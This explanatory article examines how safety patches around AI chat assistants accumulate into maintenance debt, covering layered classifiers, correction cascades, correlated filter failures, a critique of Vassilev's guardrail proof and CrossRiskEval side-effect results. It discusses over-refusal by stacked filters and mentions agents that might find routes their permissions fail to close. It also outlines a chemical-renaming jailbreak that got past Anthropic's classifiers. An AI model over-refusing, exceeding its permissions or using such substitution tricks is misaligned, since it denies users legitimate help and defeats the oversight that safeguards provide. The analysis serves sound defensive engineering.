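# Patch accumulation and maintenance debt in AI safety systems

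## Safety stacks, patches and maintenance debt: the basic terms

Patch accumulation in AI safety is the build-up, over months or years, of small protective fixes around an AI system. Companies that offer chat assistants put safeguards against harmful use around the underlying language model, and users keep finding wordings, known as jailbreaks, that get past them. Developers usually respond by adding another filter, another line of instructions or another round of training. A patch is a specific fix like these, made in response to one known failure.

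Maintenance debt is the extra work and risk that past patches add to later changes. The worry is that a long series of sensible fixes can leave a system that nobody dares to change, because the fixes undo one another or rely on one another's mistakes. Whether this happens in AI safety, and how badly, is an empirical question that is hard to answer, largely because debt is hard to distinguish from ordinary failure.

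An AI system's safety stack is the full set of safeguards around it. The phrase appears in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on severe risks from its models. Each safeguard is a layer, such as training, written instructions, filters, monitoring or permissions (limits on what the system may do, such as which files it can open). For questions about biology, according to OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology*, the company trains its models to withhold detailed laboratory steps from the general public, runs monitors that block responses that seem unsafe, sends some cases to human reviewers and enforces its rules against people who misuse the product. Developers combine safeguards because training alone has not been enough, a consistent conclusion in recent research according to *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026).

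### One assistant with four layers

A hypothetical shop that sells cleaning products has an AI assistant on its website. The assistant's system prompt, the text the developer places before every conversation, includes a rule against giving instructions for making toxic gas. An input classifier, a smaller model, scores each customer's message for harm before the assistant receives it. The assistant also has trained refusals, meaning that it tends to decline harmful requests because the developer rewarded it for doing so during training. An output classifier scores the reply before the customer receives it.

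A customer asks which products react dangerously with bleach. The input classifier gives the message a low score and passes it on. The model receives the message along with the system prompt, whose rule forbids recipes but not warnings. The message doesn't resemble the requests the model was trained to decline, so the model drafts a list of products to keep away from bleach. The output classifier scores the list as safety advice, and the customer receives it. If any layer had blocked the exchange, that would have been an over-refusal, which is the refusal or blocking of a harmless request.

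Another customer asks outright how to fill a room with chlorine gas. The input classifier stops the message, and the remaining layers never run. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) describes this arrangement as a pipeline with early rejection. It saves computing time, but the later layers rarely receive the requests that the earlier ones stop, so a developer who watches only live traffic learns little about how well the later layers would work alone.

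Classifiers of this kind can greatly reduce the attack success rate, which is the share of adversarial attempts that draw a harmful answer by a stated judging rule. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a paper from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, reports that the rate fell from 86% without the classifiers to 4.4% with them. The classifiers required 23.7% more computing and led to a 0.38% increase in refusals of harmless queries.

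### From report to patch

Suppose a third customer tells the shop's assistant to call every chemical a "food flavouring" and then asks for the gas recipe. Anthropic found that attackers could beat its classifiers with this substitution. The input classifier passes the message because it contains an odd naming scheme but no dangerous instructions. The model follows the scheme, and the output classifier passes the recipe because it mentions only flavourings. Each text looks harmless alone, so detecting the substitution requires reading them together.

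Someone reports the exchange. An engineer repeats the prompt to confirm that it works, then reads the logs to find out which layers let it through. The engineer could close the gap by blocking the phrase, adding a system-prompt line against renaming chemicals, retraining the output classifier on disguised recipes, retraining the model, or replacing the two classifiers with one that receives both the user's messages and the model's replies. The first two changes can go live the same day.

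Before release, the engineer retests the reported prompt, some rewordings of it, and a sample of harmless questions that customers may well ask, such as whether a dish soap contains food flavouring. A more careful team also reruns the jailbreaks that earlier patches blocked. Without this step, the team can miss a safeguard regression, in which a protection that worked before a change works less well after it.

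Someone should record what failed, what changed, why, and when the patch can be removed. Some teams keep such notes in a debt register, a running list of temporary fixes, but the tools do not require them. Azure AI Content Safety, Microsoft's commercial filtering service, has an optional description field for each blocked term, and Microsoft's sample code for C# and Python adds terms without filling it in. An engineer who finds an unexplained entry two years later has little information for deciding whether it still matters.

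Teams usually add a rule or filter instead of fixing the deeper cause, for understandable reasons. Harm may continue while they deliberate. An addition leaves the existing parts unchanged, so it seems safe to release after light testing. The deeper cause may also be unknown, or discovered too late to act on.

OpenAI ran into that last difficulty with a quirk of style, not a safety failure, and documented it unusually well. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. OpenAI traced the habit to training for an optional "Nerdy" personality, which accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the uses of the word. One reward signal had scored answers higher when they mentioned creatures. OpenAI retired the personality, removed the reward and filtered the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started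 training before anyone found the cause, and employees who tried it in Codex, the company's coding tool, noticed the same habit. These fixes would only help future models, so OpenAI patched GPT-5.5, which it was about to release, by adding an instruction to the prompt not to mention goblins. The instruction also forbids mention of gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, according to Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’*.

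### How the patches differ

Some patches take effect much faster than others. A new blocklist term on Microsoft's service usually takes effect within five minutes, but it catches only exact matches. For emerging incidents, Microsoft's *Custom categories* recommends a "rapid" filter, which compares new text and images with known examples by similarity of meaning or appearance. Defining one takes only a few examples, according to Microsoft's *Use the custom categories (rapid) API (preview)*. Training a dedicated classifier takes at least 50 positive examples and, as Microsoft's *Quickstart* estimates, about five to ten hours, not including any testing on new material.

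A newer type of filter can be changed without retraining. A traditional classifier learns from labelled examples and never receives the policy behind the labels, so a change of policy means new training, as OpenAI explains in *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*. The gpt-oss-safeguard model takes a written policy as part of its input, so the developer can change the filter by editing the text. However, OpenAI acknowledges in *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still perform better, and that its model can be slow and costly to run.

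Training the assistant itself has the broadest effects, sometimes broader than the developer intended. OpenAI applied the goblin-friendly reward only under the Nerdy personality, yet mentions of goblins and gremlins rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without that personality. Developers also can't delete a trained habit as they can a line of text in a prompt. The prompt instruction was so easy to remove that OpenAI published a short command for users who wanted the creatures back.

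| Patch | Speed | Reach | Removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocklist term | Minutes | Exact wording only | Delete the entry |
| System-prompt rule | As soon as the new prompt ships | Every conversation under that prompt, if the model follows the rule | Delete the line |
| Rapid filter from examples | Short; no full training run | Content similar to the examples | Withdraw the filter |
| Written policy for a reasoning classifier | As soon as the text changes | Whatever the policy covers, with some loss of accuracy | Edit the text |
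| Trained classifier | Hours, plus data collection and testing | Content resembling the training data | Return to an earlier version |
| Further training of the assistant | A new training run | Potentially all behaviour, including unrelated behaviour | More training, or an older model |

In the table, "removal" means only the mechanical act. Knowing whether removal is safe is harder. Deleting a blocked phrase takes a moment, but if the team has since trained its output classifier on traffic that lacked the phrase, the deletion exposes the classifier to material it has never handled. Records help the team judge this only if they are kept. Microsoft numbers every version of a trained category but allows only three versions per category, so a fourth revision means discarding part of the history.

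### The debt metaphor

The comparison with debt comes from ordinary software. *The WyCash Portfolio Management System* (Cunningham, 1992) describes a program for managing investments in short-term securities. A small team grew it step by step from a prototype, and revised or rewrote its mature parts many times. Cunningham wrote that shipping first-time code "is like going into debt". A little debt speeds development if the team soon repays it with a rewrite. Otherwise, every minute spent on "not-quite-right code" counts as interest, and the debt can bring a whole engineering organisation to a standstill. Cunningham did not object to borrowing, but he warned against failing to consolidate, that is, to rework the code so that it reflects what the team has learned.

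In an example from *Technical Debt* (Fowler, 2019), a new feature takes six days to add to a muddled program but would take four if the program were clean, and cleaning it up takes five days. Cleaning up first takes longer overall for one feature (nine days against six), but slightly less time for three similar features (17 days against 18). In general, if the clean-up takes P days and saves s days on each later change, it saves time overall once the number of changes exceeds P/s, which is 2.5 here.

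In Fowler's account, the interest comes due only when somebody changes the code, whereas a bank charges interest as time passes. An ugly part of a program that nobody needs to change can stay as it is. Some safety patches are surely like this. A blocked phrase takes almost no work to keep if nobody later changes the part of the stack around it.

But the stack faces attackers as well as engineers, so we need three quantities instead of Fowler's two. Principal is the work needed to close a gap when it is created. Interest is the growth in that work over time. Exposure is the risk of harm while the gap stays open. In the shop's case (the figures are invented), the principal is the ten working days it would take to replace the two classifiers with a joint one. The engineer blocks "food flavouring" instead. Over the following year, colleagues add rules for "spices", "perfumes" and a code based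 on chess pieces, and tune both classifiers around those rules. The replacement would now take sixteen days, because somebody must first work out what each rule is for and whether the new classifier makes it unnecessary. The extra six days are interest. O'Reilly's *Act with Prudence* describes the same process in ordinary code, where later design choices build on an unfixed problem and make it harder to repair. Meanwhile, any customer who thinks of a new code word can still get the recipe. This exposure continues even if nobody changes the stack, and it depends on how many people are trying and how much harm a success would do, which engineering days don't measure.

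Anthropic cleared a principal of roughly this kind when it replaced its separate input and output classifiers with a single one that receives the whole exchange. The change cut successful jailbreaks by human testers by more than half but increased computation by 50%. The company then added a first check that uses little computation, so that only suspicious exchanges reach the more demanding classifier. Anthropic reports that the finished system has an overhead of about 1% and refused 0.05% of harmless queries over a month of real traffic. These figures are all the company's own measurements. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a conference paper on the system, describes the design in more detail. Anthropic published no figures on how hard the old arrangement had become to change, so it is unknown whether it had accumulated any interest.

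### What counts as debt

Cunningham was writing about first-time code, but *Managing Technical Debt*, a later article in *Communications of the ACM*, notes that debt can arise in many other ways, and a late patch can create it as easily as an early shortcut. A metaphor this flexible risks being applied to everything that goes wrong. In *On AI Safety and Security Technical Debt in Engineering AI-Enabled Systems*, Tukur, Adeyemo and colleagues (2026) reviewed 60 studies and sorted what they found into 31 types of debt, including algorithmic bias and "ethical debt". They build on earlier work, notably a 2015 paper by Sculley and colleagues at Google on debt in machine-learning systems, and point out that such debt often stays hidden until something fails. Their list is useful for finding problems but too broad for deciding whether patches cause them.

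A narrower test is needed, under which a patch is debt only if it makes later changes harder or riskier. Based on what OpenAI has published, the goblin instruction does not meet this test, because it is short, its purpose is known and anyone can remove it. A single failed filter does not meet it either. If the shop's input classifier misses a plain request for chlorine gas, that is a defect, perhaps a serious one, but it does not by itself make the next change harder. Problems that nobody can solve are also not debt. Anthropic acknowledges that no AI system on the market has perfectly robust defences, and the part of that weakness which no known method would remove is exposure without principal, because the developer has not put off any repair.

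Three signs would point to debt in this narrower sense.

A later fix can undo an earlier one. Suppose the shop retrains its assistant to stop refusing innocent questions about bleach, and a jailbreak that earlier training had blocked starts to work again. To detect this, someone has to rerun the jailbreak after the new fix. Because a model may answer the same prompt differently each time, they have to run it enough times to tell a real change from chance.

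A change in one layer can break another that depends on it. For example, the shop's output classifier may have learned from the old model's replies, which opened every refusal with the same apology. When a new model words its refusals differently, the unchanged classifier begins to flag them as harmful answers. This dependence is different from simply losing a layer. If the shop switches off its input classifier, more attacks will succeed, but that alone doesn't show that the output classifier relied on it. The evidence for that would be a change in the output classifier's own error rate after the input classifier was changed.

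Making a change safely takes more work as patches accumulate. This is the hardest sign to establish, because it requires comparable changes to the same stack at different times, with a record of the hours, tests and new over-refusals that each one brought. Fowler admits that such estimates are poor even for ordinary software. The relevant comparison is between the time it takes to add the sixth filter safely and the time it takes to add the fifty-first. Rising total running costs prove little, since fifty filters cost more to run than five even if each was equally easy to add.

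## What engineering theory predicts when corrections are stacked

If the fifty-first filter takes longer to add safely than the sixth, something about the first fifty must be the cause. Engineers had identified possible causes well before chat assistants became common. In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), Sculley, Holt and colleagues drew on their work at Google to explain why systems that learn from data are quick to build and expensive to maintain. They argue that such systems need all the upkeep of ordinary code and also develop dependencies through data that are hard to detect by reading the code.

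The paper is based on experience, not measurements. Its examples are advertisements, product numbers and spam, and it doesn't cover jailbreaks or refusals, so applying its ideas to a safety stack is inference except in the few documented cases below.

### Entanglement and correction cascades

A learned system is entangled when changing one part of it alters the behaviour of the others. Suppose a model combines a hundred signals into one prediction. If one signal's values shift and the developer retrains the model, the weights on the other ninety-nine may all change. Adding or dropping a signal can have the same effect. Sculley and colleagues call this the CACE principle, for "Changing Anything Changes Everything", and extend it to training settings, thresholds and the choice of data.

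The principle fits further training of an assistant well, because all its behaviours depend on the same weights. OpenAI's goblins, which spread from one personality to the others, look like an example. The principle fits separately built layers less well. Adding a blocklist term changes which messages reach the output classifier, but not the classifier's weights. For a stack of separate filters, "everything" is therefore an exaggeration, and a developer has to work out which layers depend on which.

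Separate layers can still become entangled through their errors. Sculley and colleagues point out that combining models often works because they make different mistakes. Improving one model can therefore harm the combination if its remaining mistakes overlap more with the others'. The same could happen with safeguards. Suppose an output classifier misses 10 of 100 harmful requests and an input classifier misses a different 15, so together they catch all 100. The developer then retrains the input classifier, using the output classifier's verdicts as labels. It now misses only 10, but the output classifier misses the same 10, so all 10 get through.

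A correction cascade is a chain of components, each built to correct the errors of the one before. It usually starts when a team has a model for one problem, needs to solve a slightly different one, and trains a small second model to adjust the first one's output. Later the team trains a third to adjust the second. Each step saves time, but anyone who wants to improve the first model must now work out how the change will affect the rest. Eventually the chain can reach what Sculley and colleagues call an improvement deadlock, in which making any single component more accurate makes the whole system worse.

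Safety stacks seem especially prone to this because every patch is a correction. If an assistant says too much about medicines, the developer may tune an output classifier to catch the excess, then write exemptions for pharmacists it wrongly blocks. If a later model said less about medicines, both corrections would target a problem that no longer existed.

### A better classifier in a worse stack

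The smallest cascade needs only a classifier and a threshold. In a hypothetical health service, a classifier scores each message from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful), and the stack blocks anything that scores 0.5 or more. On medical questions, the classifier scores 0.2 too high. A patient's question about safe doses should score 0.4 but scores 0.6, so the patient receives a refusal. Retraining the classifier would take weeks, so an engineer instead raises the blocking threshold for medical questions to 0.7, which cancels the error exactly.

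Months later another team retrains the classifier and removes the bias, but nobody changes the threshold of 0.7. Consider a harmful request that should score 0.6. The old classifier scored it 0.8, so the stack blocked it. The new classifier correctly scores it 0.6, so the request passes, and the stack performs worse even though the classifier has improved.

| | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
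| Old classifier, scoring 0.2 too high | Blocks requests that deserve 0.3 or more: over-refusal | Blocks requests that deserve 0.5 or more: as intended |
| Retrained classifier, unbiased | Blocks requests that deserve 0.5 or more: as intended | Blocks only requests that deserve 0.7 or more: harmful requests pass |

Two of the four combinations work, and no single change leads from one to the other. The retraining team's tests would not reveal the problem, because the classifier's error on medical questions has fallen from 0.2 to zero. A test of the whole stack would reveal it, provided the test included harmful medical requests whose correct scores are between 0.5 and 0.7. But a team that ran such a test without knowing about the threshold might well conclude that the new classifier was unsafe and keep the biased one, which would be an improvement deadlock. The team can resolve it by changing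 the classifier and the threshold together in one release, which takes minutes if somebody wrote down why the threshold is 0.7.

The health service is invented, but Sculley and colleagues describe both of its problems. They warn that a manually set threshold may become invalid when the model behind it updates, and that silently correcting a miscalibrated signal can suddenly affect anything that has adapted to the error. OpenAI's *Moderation*, the guide to a free service that scores text and images for harmful content, similarly warns that customers may have to recalibrate their own rules that rely on its scores, because OpenAI plans to upgrade the underlying model continuously. The warning shows that the company takes the problem seriously, but not that any customer's filter has failed because of it.

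Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021) show in *Fixes That Fail* that a change that improves one component on its own test can make a later component worse, even after the developer retrains the later one. They call this a self-defeating improvement. The obvious remedy of readjusting everything downstream after each upstream improvement may therefore not be enough.

Wu and colleagues' main example comes from the vision software of a self-driving car. One model estimates disparity, the offset between the left and right camera images, from which the system calculates distance. Other models use the result to detect cars and pedestrians. Wu and colleagues replaced the disparity model with one whose average error was lower (1.21 against 1.28) and retrained the detectors. Average precision in detecting cars, a score out of 100, fell from 39.91 to 38.75 with one type of detector and from 33.64 to 32.78 with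 another. This is probably because the new model was more accurate on nearby objects but less accurate on distant ones, and most cars are far away.

With one detector, precision on pedestrians fell further, from 34.42 to 27.64, even though Wu and colleagues scored it only on people within 20 metres, where the new distance estimates were better. They suspected that noisy data on distant pedestrians was harming the training. When they trained the detector only on nearby pedestrians, the better disparity model raised precision from 30.53 to 34.20.

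Better components can still improve the whole system. Car detection rose to 68.06 with perfect disparity maps. The harm came when a component improved slightly on average but became less accurate where the next model needed accuracy. A safety classifier could plausibly fail in the same way if retraining improved its average performance across all topics but made it worse at distinguishing dangerous from harmless chemistry. A new threshold could not restore that distinction because the classifier's scores would no longer contain it.

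### Hidden users, loops and settings

An undeclared consumer is a component that relies on the output of another component, whose owners don't know about it. Suppose that the health service's abuse team reads classifier scores from a shared log and suspends accounts with a high average. The retraining lowers every medical score by 0.2, so suspensions fall, and the abuse team can't find out why. The classifier's owners can't warn the abuse team because they don't know it uses the scores. Sculley and colleagues say that such hidden links can make any change to a model much harder, even an improvement, and that engineers tend to create them when a deadline is near and they use the most convenient signal.

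*The Price of Safety* (2026) describes a hidden dependency between safeguards, which researchers found while testing ways to protect an AI agent's memory from planted falsehoods. When they wrapped four defences around one another, a component for reordering retrieved memories lost access to the memory store and failed on every question. They noticed because the program crashed, and they fixed the fault before the runs they report, but they add that a silent failure could have looked like a valid result. The fault was an ordinary coding error and involved no learned error.

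Feedback loops are harder to find. In a direct loop, a model influences the data that will later train it. In a hidden loop, two systems affect each other through the outside world. Sculley and colleagues give the example of a web page on which one system picks products and another picks reviews. Improving either system changes what people click, which changes the data the other learns from. Attackers and ordinary users could create similar effects in a safety stack, though the two cases here are conjecture. Attackers might respond to a stricter input classifier by disguising their requests, and the output classifier would then encounter disguises that were rare when its developer trained it. Harmless users might learn to avoid a word that triggers refusals, in which case complaints would stop and the faulty rule would look accurate. Neither effect would be visible in the code.

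The last of these problems, configuration debt, builds up in a system's settings. Sculley and colleagues write that in a mature system under active development, the lines of configuration can far outnumber the lines of ordinary code, and each line could contain a mistake. Safety settings could multiply quickly. OpenAI's moderation service, for example, returns scores in 13 categories for both the user's text and the model's reply. A customer who wanted a separate threshold for each score would have 26 numbers to maintain, or 78 across three products, and an upgrade of the underlying model could make any of them wrong.

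### The arithmetic of adding layers

Any two layers might interact, and n layers form n(n−1)/2 pairs. Four layers form 6 pairs and twenty form 190. Since a new layer forms a pair with every existing one, the sixth layer adds 5 pairs and the fifty-first adds 50. If every pair needed its own check, the work of adding a layer would grow in proportion to the number already there.

The 190 pairs are possible interactions, and many may be unrelated, such as a rule about chlorine and a rule about passwords. A team also doesn't have to test pairs one at a time. It can test all the layers together by running the whole stack on old jailbreaks, although this won't identify which layers caused a failure. Switching off one layer at a time narrows the search in 20 runs instead of 190, and Sculley and colleagues recommend the equivalent procedure for finding input signals that a model doesn't need.

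On the other hand, problems can involve more than two layers at once. Wu and colleagues raise the possibility of three models whose errors cancel out, and twenty layers contain 1,140 sets of three. Testing changes one at a time can also miss their combined effects. In *MedForge-RSI* (2026), a self-updating detector of faked medical images accepted seven changes at once. Each was safe on its own, but together they caused damage that ten further rounds of updates did not undo.

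Stacking filters can increase false refusals. If ten filters each block 1% of harmless requests and err independently, a harmless request gets past all of them with probability 0.99¹⁰, or about 90.4%, so together they block about 9.6%. If all ten err on the same requests, they block only 1%.

| Layers, each blocking 1% of harmless requests | Pairs | Blocked together if errors are independent | Blocked together if errors coincide |
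|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 3.9% | 1% |
| 10 | 45 | 9.6% | 1% |
| 20 | 190 | 18.2% | 1% |
| 50 | 1,225 | 39.5% | 1% |

Because wrongful refusals add up across filters, past patches can make the next one harder to add even when no filter depends on another. A developer who wants ten independent filters to block no more than 1% of harmless requests in total must hold each to about 0.1%. Adding an eleventh then means retuning the other ten or accepting more refusals. The problem is much smaller if each filter is very accurate. Ten independent filters that each blocked 0.05% of harmless requests, the rate Anthropic reports for its finished classifier system, would together block only about 0.5%.

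Coinciding errors keep false refusals down, but they let more attacks through. For two layers that judge the same message, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the share of attacks that pass both as

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1−p₁)p₂(1−p₂)),

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares that pass each layer and ρ is the correlation between their failures. If each layer misses 10% of attacks and the failures are unrelated (ρ = 0), 1% pass both. At a correlation of 0.5 the figure is 5.5%, and at 1 it is the full 10%. A second layer is still worth having at 5.5%, since it stops nearly half of what the first one misses, but it is worth much less than a developer who multiplied 10% by 10% would expect.

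Developers have little reason to assume that failures are unrelated. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) cites evidence that language models from different vendors agree on most of the cases that both get wrong. It also cites Knight and Leveson's finding that, in ordinary software, separately written versions of the same program did not fail independently. Physicists who protect large experiments with successive barriers have the same difficulty. According to *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), nobody can infer the joint effect of barriers by counting them.

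The formula also doesn't account for interactions between layers. In a working stack, layers often run in sequence, and one may alter the text that the next receives. When Alotaibi and Ahmed tested an assembled stack, it produced more false refusals than they had estimated from single layers. They also found that a filter set to block 1% of one collection of harmless text blocked a different percentage of another. The 1% and 9.6% in the example are therefore not forecasts for a real product.

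### Four reasons why safety debt might be harder to manage

Wallich and Douglas (2026), in *Position*, define AI safety debt as the cost of closing the accumulated gaps between a system's actual safety approach and the one it needs. This definition is broader than maintenance debt because it includes gaps that patches didn't create. They recommend a debt register and give four reasons why such debt is harder to manage than the ordinary kind.

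They argue that capabilities and contexts shift unpredictably. If a shop's assistant gains the power to place orders, its old safeguards may become inadequate even though nobody has edited them, which adds to exposure and not to interest. But ordinary software also has to work in a changing world, as Sculley and colleagues stress, and developers choose when to release a stronger model and can test it first. A stronger model may even reduce the debt, if it can apply a written policy that used to require a specially trained classifier. AI systems seem to differ from ordinary software in degree.

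Closing a gap may also require solving an open scientific problem. Such a gap does differ from ordinary debt, because a team with enough time can rewrite a muddled program, but nobody knows how to make a language model refuse every harmful request and no harmless one. The gap is therefore exposure without principal, and not debt in the narrower sense. Wallich and Douglas could reply that the developer chose to release the system anyway. That is a fair point about responsibility, and it is strongest when the developer passed over a safer design that was already available.

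A third difficulty is that the harm falls largely on outsiders. Cunningham's programmers dealt with the consequences of their own shortcuts. With a safety stack, the developer's engineers bear the interest, but the exposure falls mainly on people who may never have used the product. The developer therefore has a normal business reason to keep interest low but a weaker reason to reduce exposure, unless the harm leads to lawsuits or damages its reputation. This argument is sound, but it applies equally to a company that stores its customers' data carelessly.

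Finally, adversaries and AI systems may actively exploit the gaps. Attackers are familiar in computer security, but they set safety debt apart from the untidy internal programs that Fowler had in mind. A flaw that ordinary users would meet once in a million messages can become routine when somebody publishes the wording that triggers it. Including AI systems is more unusual, because older software does not search for holes in its own restrictions. An agent that pursues a task persistently may find a route that its permissions fail to close, even with no attacker involved. Wallich and Douglas say only that this may happen. If it does, exposure will tend to grow as the system that the stack is supposed to restrain becomes more capable.

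These mostly explain why gaps become more dangerous or why developers leave them open. None implies that the fifty-first filter is harder to add than the sixth. That prediction depends on either the mechanisms that Sculley and colleagues describe or how false refusals add up across filters.

### Vassilev's argument that guardrails can never be complete

In *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, Vassilev (2025), a scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), argues that developers can never finish patching because no finite set of guardrails is robust to every prompt. If this is correct, maintenance debt has no upper limit. The article appeared in the magazine *IEEE Security & Privacy* in May 2026, and NIST announced it as a mathematical proof the following month.

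Vassilev's argument extends Gödel's incompleteness theorem of 1931, which shows that a finite set of mathematical rules leaves some true statements unprovable. In the preprint, Vassilev treats guardrails as a checker, a procedure that accepts a statement only when it can verify a proof of that statement.

1. Take all the prompts that a policy blocks. There are infinitely many, because anyone can lengthen a blocked prompt by putting a harmless sentence in front of it.
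2. Choose a large number n and consider the statement "every program that outputs x is longer than n", where x is one of the blocked prompts. Only finitely many programs have length n or less, and each outputs at most one prompt. The statement is therefore true of infinitely many blocked prompts.
3. Now write a program that searches through the blocked prompts and all possible proofs, and outputs the first x for which the checker accepts a proof of that statement.
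4. This program is short. It consists of a part of fixed length plus the number n, which takes only about log₂ n bits to write down. For a large enough n, the whole program is shorter than n.
5. If the program ever output a prompt, that prompt would have a program shorter than n, contrary to what the checker had just accepted. So it never outputs anything, and the checker cannot prove the statement for any x, although it is true of infinitely many.

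Vassilev's proof doesn't support the conclusion that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy. The unprovable statement is about the length of the programs that output a prompt, which has nothing to do with whether the prompt is harmful. A rule that blocks every message containing the word "chlorine" works without proving anything about program lengths. Earlier in the article, Vassilev offers a more relevant statement, that x is a prompt the policy deems unacceptable, but the proof uses the one about program length.

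The definition of the set in step 1 is also a problem. Vassilev defines it as the prompts that the policy deems unacceptable "and blocks", so every prompt in the proof is one that the guardrails already stop, and successful jailbreaks fall outside the set. Redefining the set as the prompts that the guardrails ought to block would not repair the argument, because the program in step 3 has to go through the set. It would need a fixed procedure for recognising every prompt that deserves blocking, and a developer who had that procedure could use it as a perfect filter.

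A single rule that refuses everything is also a counterexample, because it is a finite set of guardrails and no prompt gets past it. Any valid version of the claim must therefore take usefulness as a premise and say that no finite set of guardrails can block every harmful prompt while letting every harmless one through. Vassilev's definition of alignment does require the system to process acceptable prompts, but the proof never uses that requirement.

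Vassilev offers a second theorem for real assistants, which accept only prompts of limited length. The number of possible prompts is then finite, so a table that marked each one "allow" or "block" would itself be a finite set of guardrails. No organisation could build this table because there are far too many prompts, but that obstacle is practical rather than logical. The proof also has a gap. In one of its two cases, the chosen statement is false, and Vassilev counts the checker's failure to prove it as success, although the theorem requires a true statement.

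The version of the claim that requires a system to be useful is still plausible, and Vassilev's informal remarks on ambiguity support it better than the theorem does. The request "Show me how people break encryption systems used by banks" could come from a historian, a cryptography student or a thief. A filter that receives only those words must treat all three alike. Anthropic, for one, already accepts the practical conclusion.

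Even a flawless proof that failures exist would not establish how often they occur. A filter that fails on one prompt in ten and one that fails on one in ten billion would both count as non-robust, but a developer would much prefer the second. Because attackers search deliberately, the effort needed to find a failure matters as well as how common failures are. Vassilev acknowledges that the proof gives attackers no method for finding failures, and sees this as an opportunity for defenders.

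### The price of continuous updates

Vassilev's practical advice doesn't depend on the theorem. As NIST summarises it, developers should use red teams (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) to discover new adversarial prompts before real attackers do, continuously update the guardrails against those prompts, and prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make finding a new exploit cost more than attackers can afford. Vassilev concedes that this "may be expensive".

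The total work depends on whether updates get harder as they accumulate. Suppose the first update takes a days and each earlier update adds b days to every later one. Then N updates take aN + bN(N−1)/2 days, where N(N−1)/2 is the same count of pairs as before. If a is one day, a hundred updates take 100 days when b is zero. When b is a twentieth of a day, they take about 348 days, and the hundredth update alone takes almost six. These figures are invented, but they show how interactions that each add too little time to notice could come to account for most of the work.

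Vassilev argues for updating because prompts that beat the old policy may fail against the new one. But an update can also let through requests that were previously blocked, as happened in the health service when a request that the old classifier and threshold had stopped got through after an improvement. A developer can avoid this by only adding rules that block, since a new block cannot release anything that an old one stops. False refusals can then rise but not fall. Retraining or replacing a filter can reduce them, at the risk of a safeguard regression.

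So the advice is compatible with keeping debt low if "update" sometimes means merging or removing rules, and if the developer counts this work as part of the effort of defence. A determined developer can keep pace with attackers for a long time if b is close to zero, but if b is large, each round of patching slows the developer's response to the next attack, a delay the attackers don't share. Neither Vassilev nor Sculley and colleagues give a value for b, and Sculley and colleagues warn that a team's ability to move quickly today is not evidence that its debt is low.

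## Experiments that add one defence and measure other risks

The simplest way to look for hidden interactions is to add one defence to a model and measure the risks it did not target. A cross-risk interaction is a change in one risk caused by a defence aimed at another, such as a privacy fix that makes a model more willing to help with crimes. In *One Risk Down, Another Up*, Meng, Cong and colleagues (2025) used their CrossRiskEval method to look for such changes in 32 defended language models. They found statistically significant interactions in 77.1% of 166 comparisons, and the untargeted risk rose more often than it fell.

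### How CrossRiskEval measures a side effect

CrossRiskEval describes a model M by a list of nine risk scores, R(M) = [r₁, …, r₉]. A defence against one risk turns M into a defended model. Developers usually check only whether the targeted score has fallen. Meng and colleagues also check the scores outside the defence's own category, and express each change relative to where it started:

relative change = (mean score after − mean score before) / mean score before × 100%.

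The researchers run every test five times on both models. Each pair of runs shares a random seed, which controls the randomness in a model's word choice. If a paired t-test gives p < 0.05, they call a rise in the other risk a conflict and a fall a synergy. They label everything else inconclusive.

| Category | Score | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Toxicity | Average toxicity of replies to jailbreak prompts |
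| Safety | Misuse | Share of harmful instructions the model does not refuse |
| Safety | Exaggerated safety | Share of harmless requests it refuses (over-refusal) |
| Fairness | Bias recognition | Error rate in telling stereotypes from their opposites |
| Fairness | Bias agreement | Share of stereotyped statements it agrees with |
| Fairness | Bias query | Share of stereotyped questions it does not refuse |
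| Privacy | Privacy agreement | Distance from human judgements about privacy |
| Privacy | Privacy query | Share of direct requests for private information it does not refuse |
| Privacy | Privacy leakage | Share of replies that give a real person's correct email address |

Meng and colleagues made 18 of the defended models by applying six defences to each of three open models: Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion and Gemma 2 with 2 billion. The other 14, with 7 to 13 billion parameters, came from the researchers who had published the defences. Each of the 32 models has six scores, which gives 192 comparisons. Meng and colleagues excluded 26 from their totals because the risk started at 5% or less and moved by less than five percentage points, so a tiny change could look large in relative terms. For example, the share of private requests that Gemma did not refuse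 fell from 2.4% to 1.6%, a relative drop of a third.

All 32 defences change the model's own weights. Meng and colleagues deliberately excluded filters placed around a model, so their results apply mainly to patches that train the assistant further. The models are also much smaller than leading commercial ones. Each received only one defence, so the experiment can't show whether a tenth defence does more damage than the first.

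### Which risks rose and which fell

| Models | Comparisons | Other risk rose | Other risk fell | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 made for the experiment | 97 | 42 | 37 | 18 |
| 14 released by other researchers | 69 | 41 | 8 | 20 |
| All 32 | 166 | 83 | 45 | 38 |

The other risk rose in exactly half of the comparisons. The finding that most side effects are harmful depends heavily on the released models. In the 18 models made for the experiment, rises and falls were almost equally common, but the balance differed greatly by type of defence. Fairness defences raised other risks in 22 comparisons and lowered them in 8, while safety defences raised them in 9 and lowered them in 17. For example, after safety training with DPO, a method that uses pairs of preferred and rejected answers, the smallest Llama model agreed with 29% of stereotyped statements, down from 75%.

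Meng and colleagues applied NPO, a method for making a model forget chosen material, to the same Llama model to protect private data. The share of harmful instructions that the model did not refuse rose from 37.1% to 50.2%. Meta, the model's developer, had already trained it to refuse such requests, so the privacy fix caused a safeguard regression. Another forgetting method, RMU, lowered the share from 37.1% to 34.0%.

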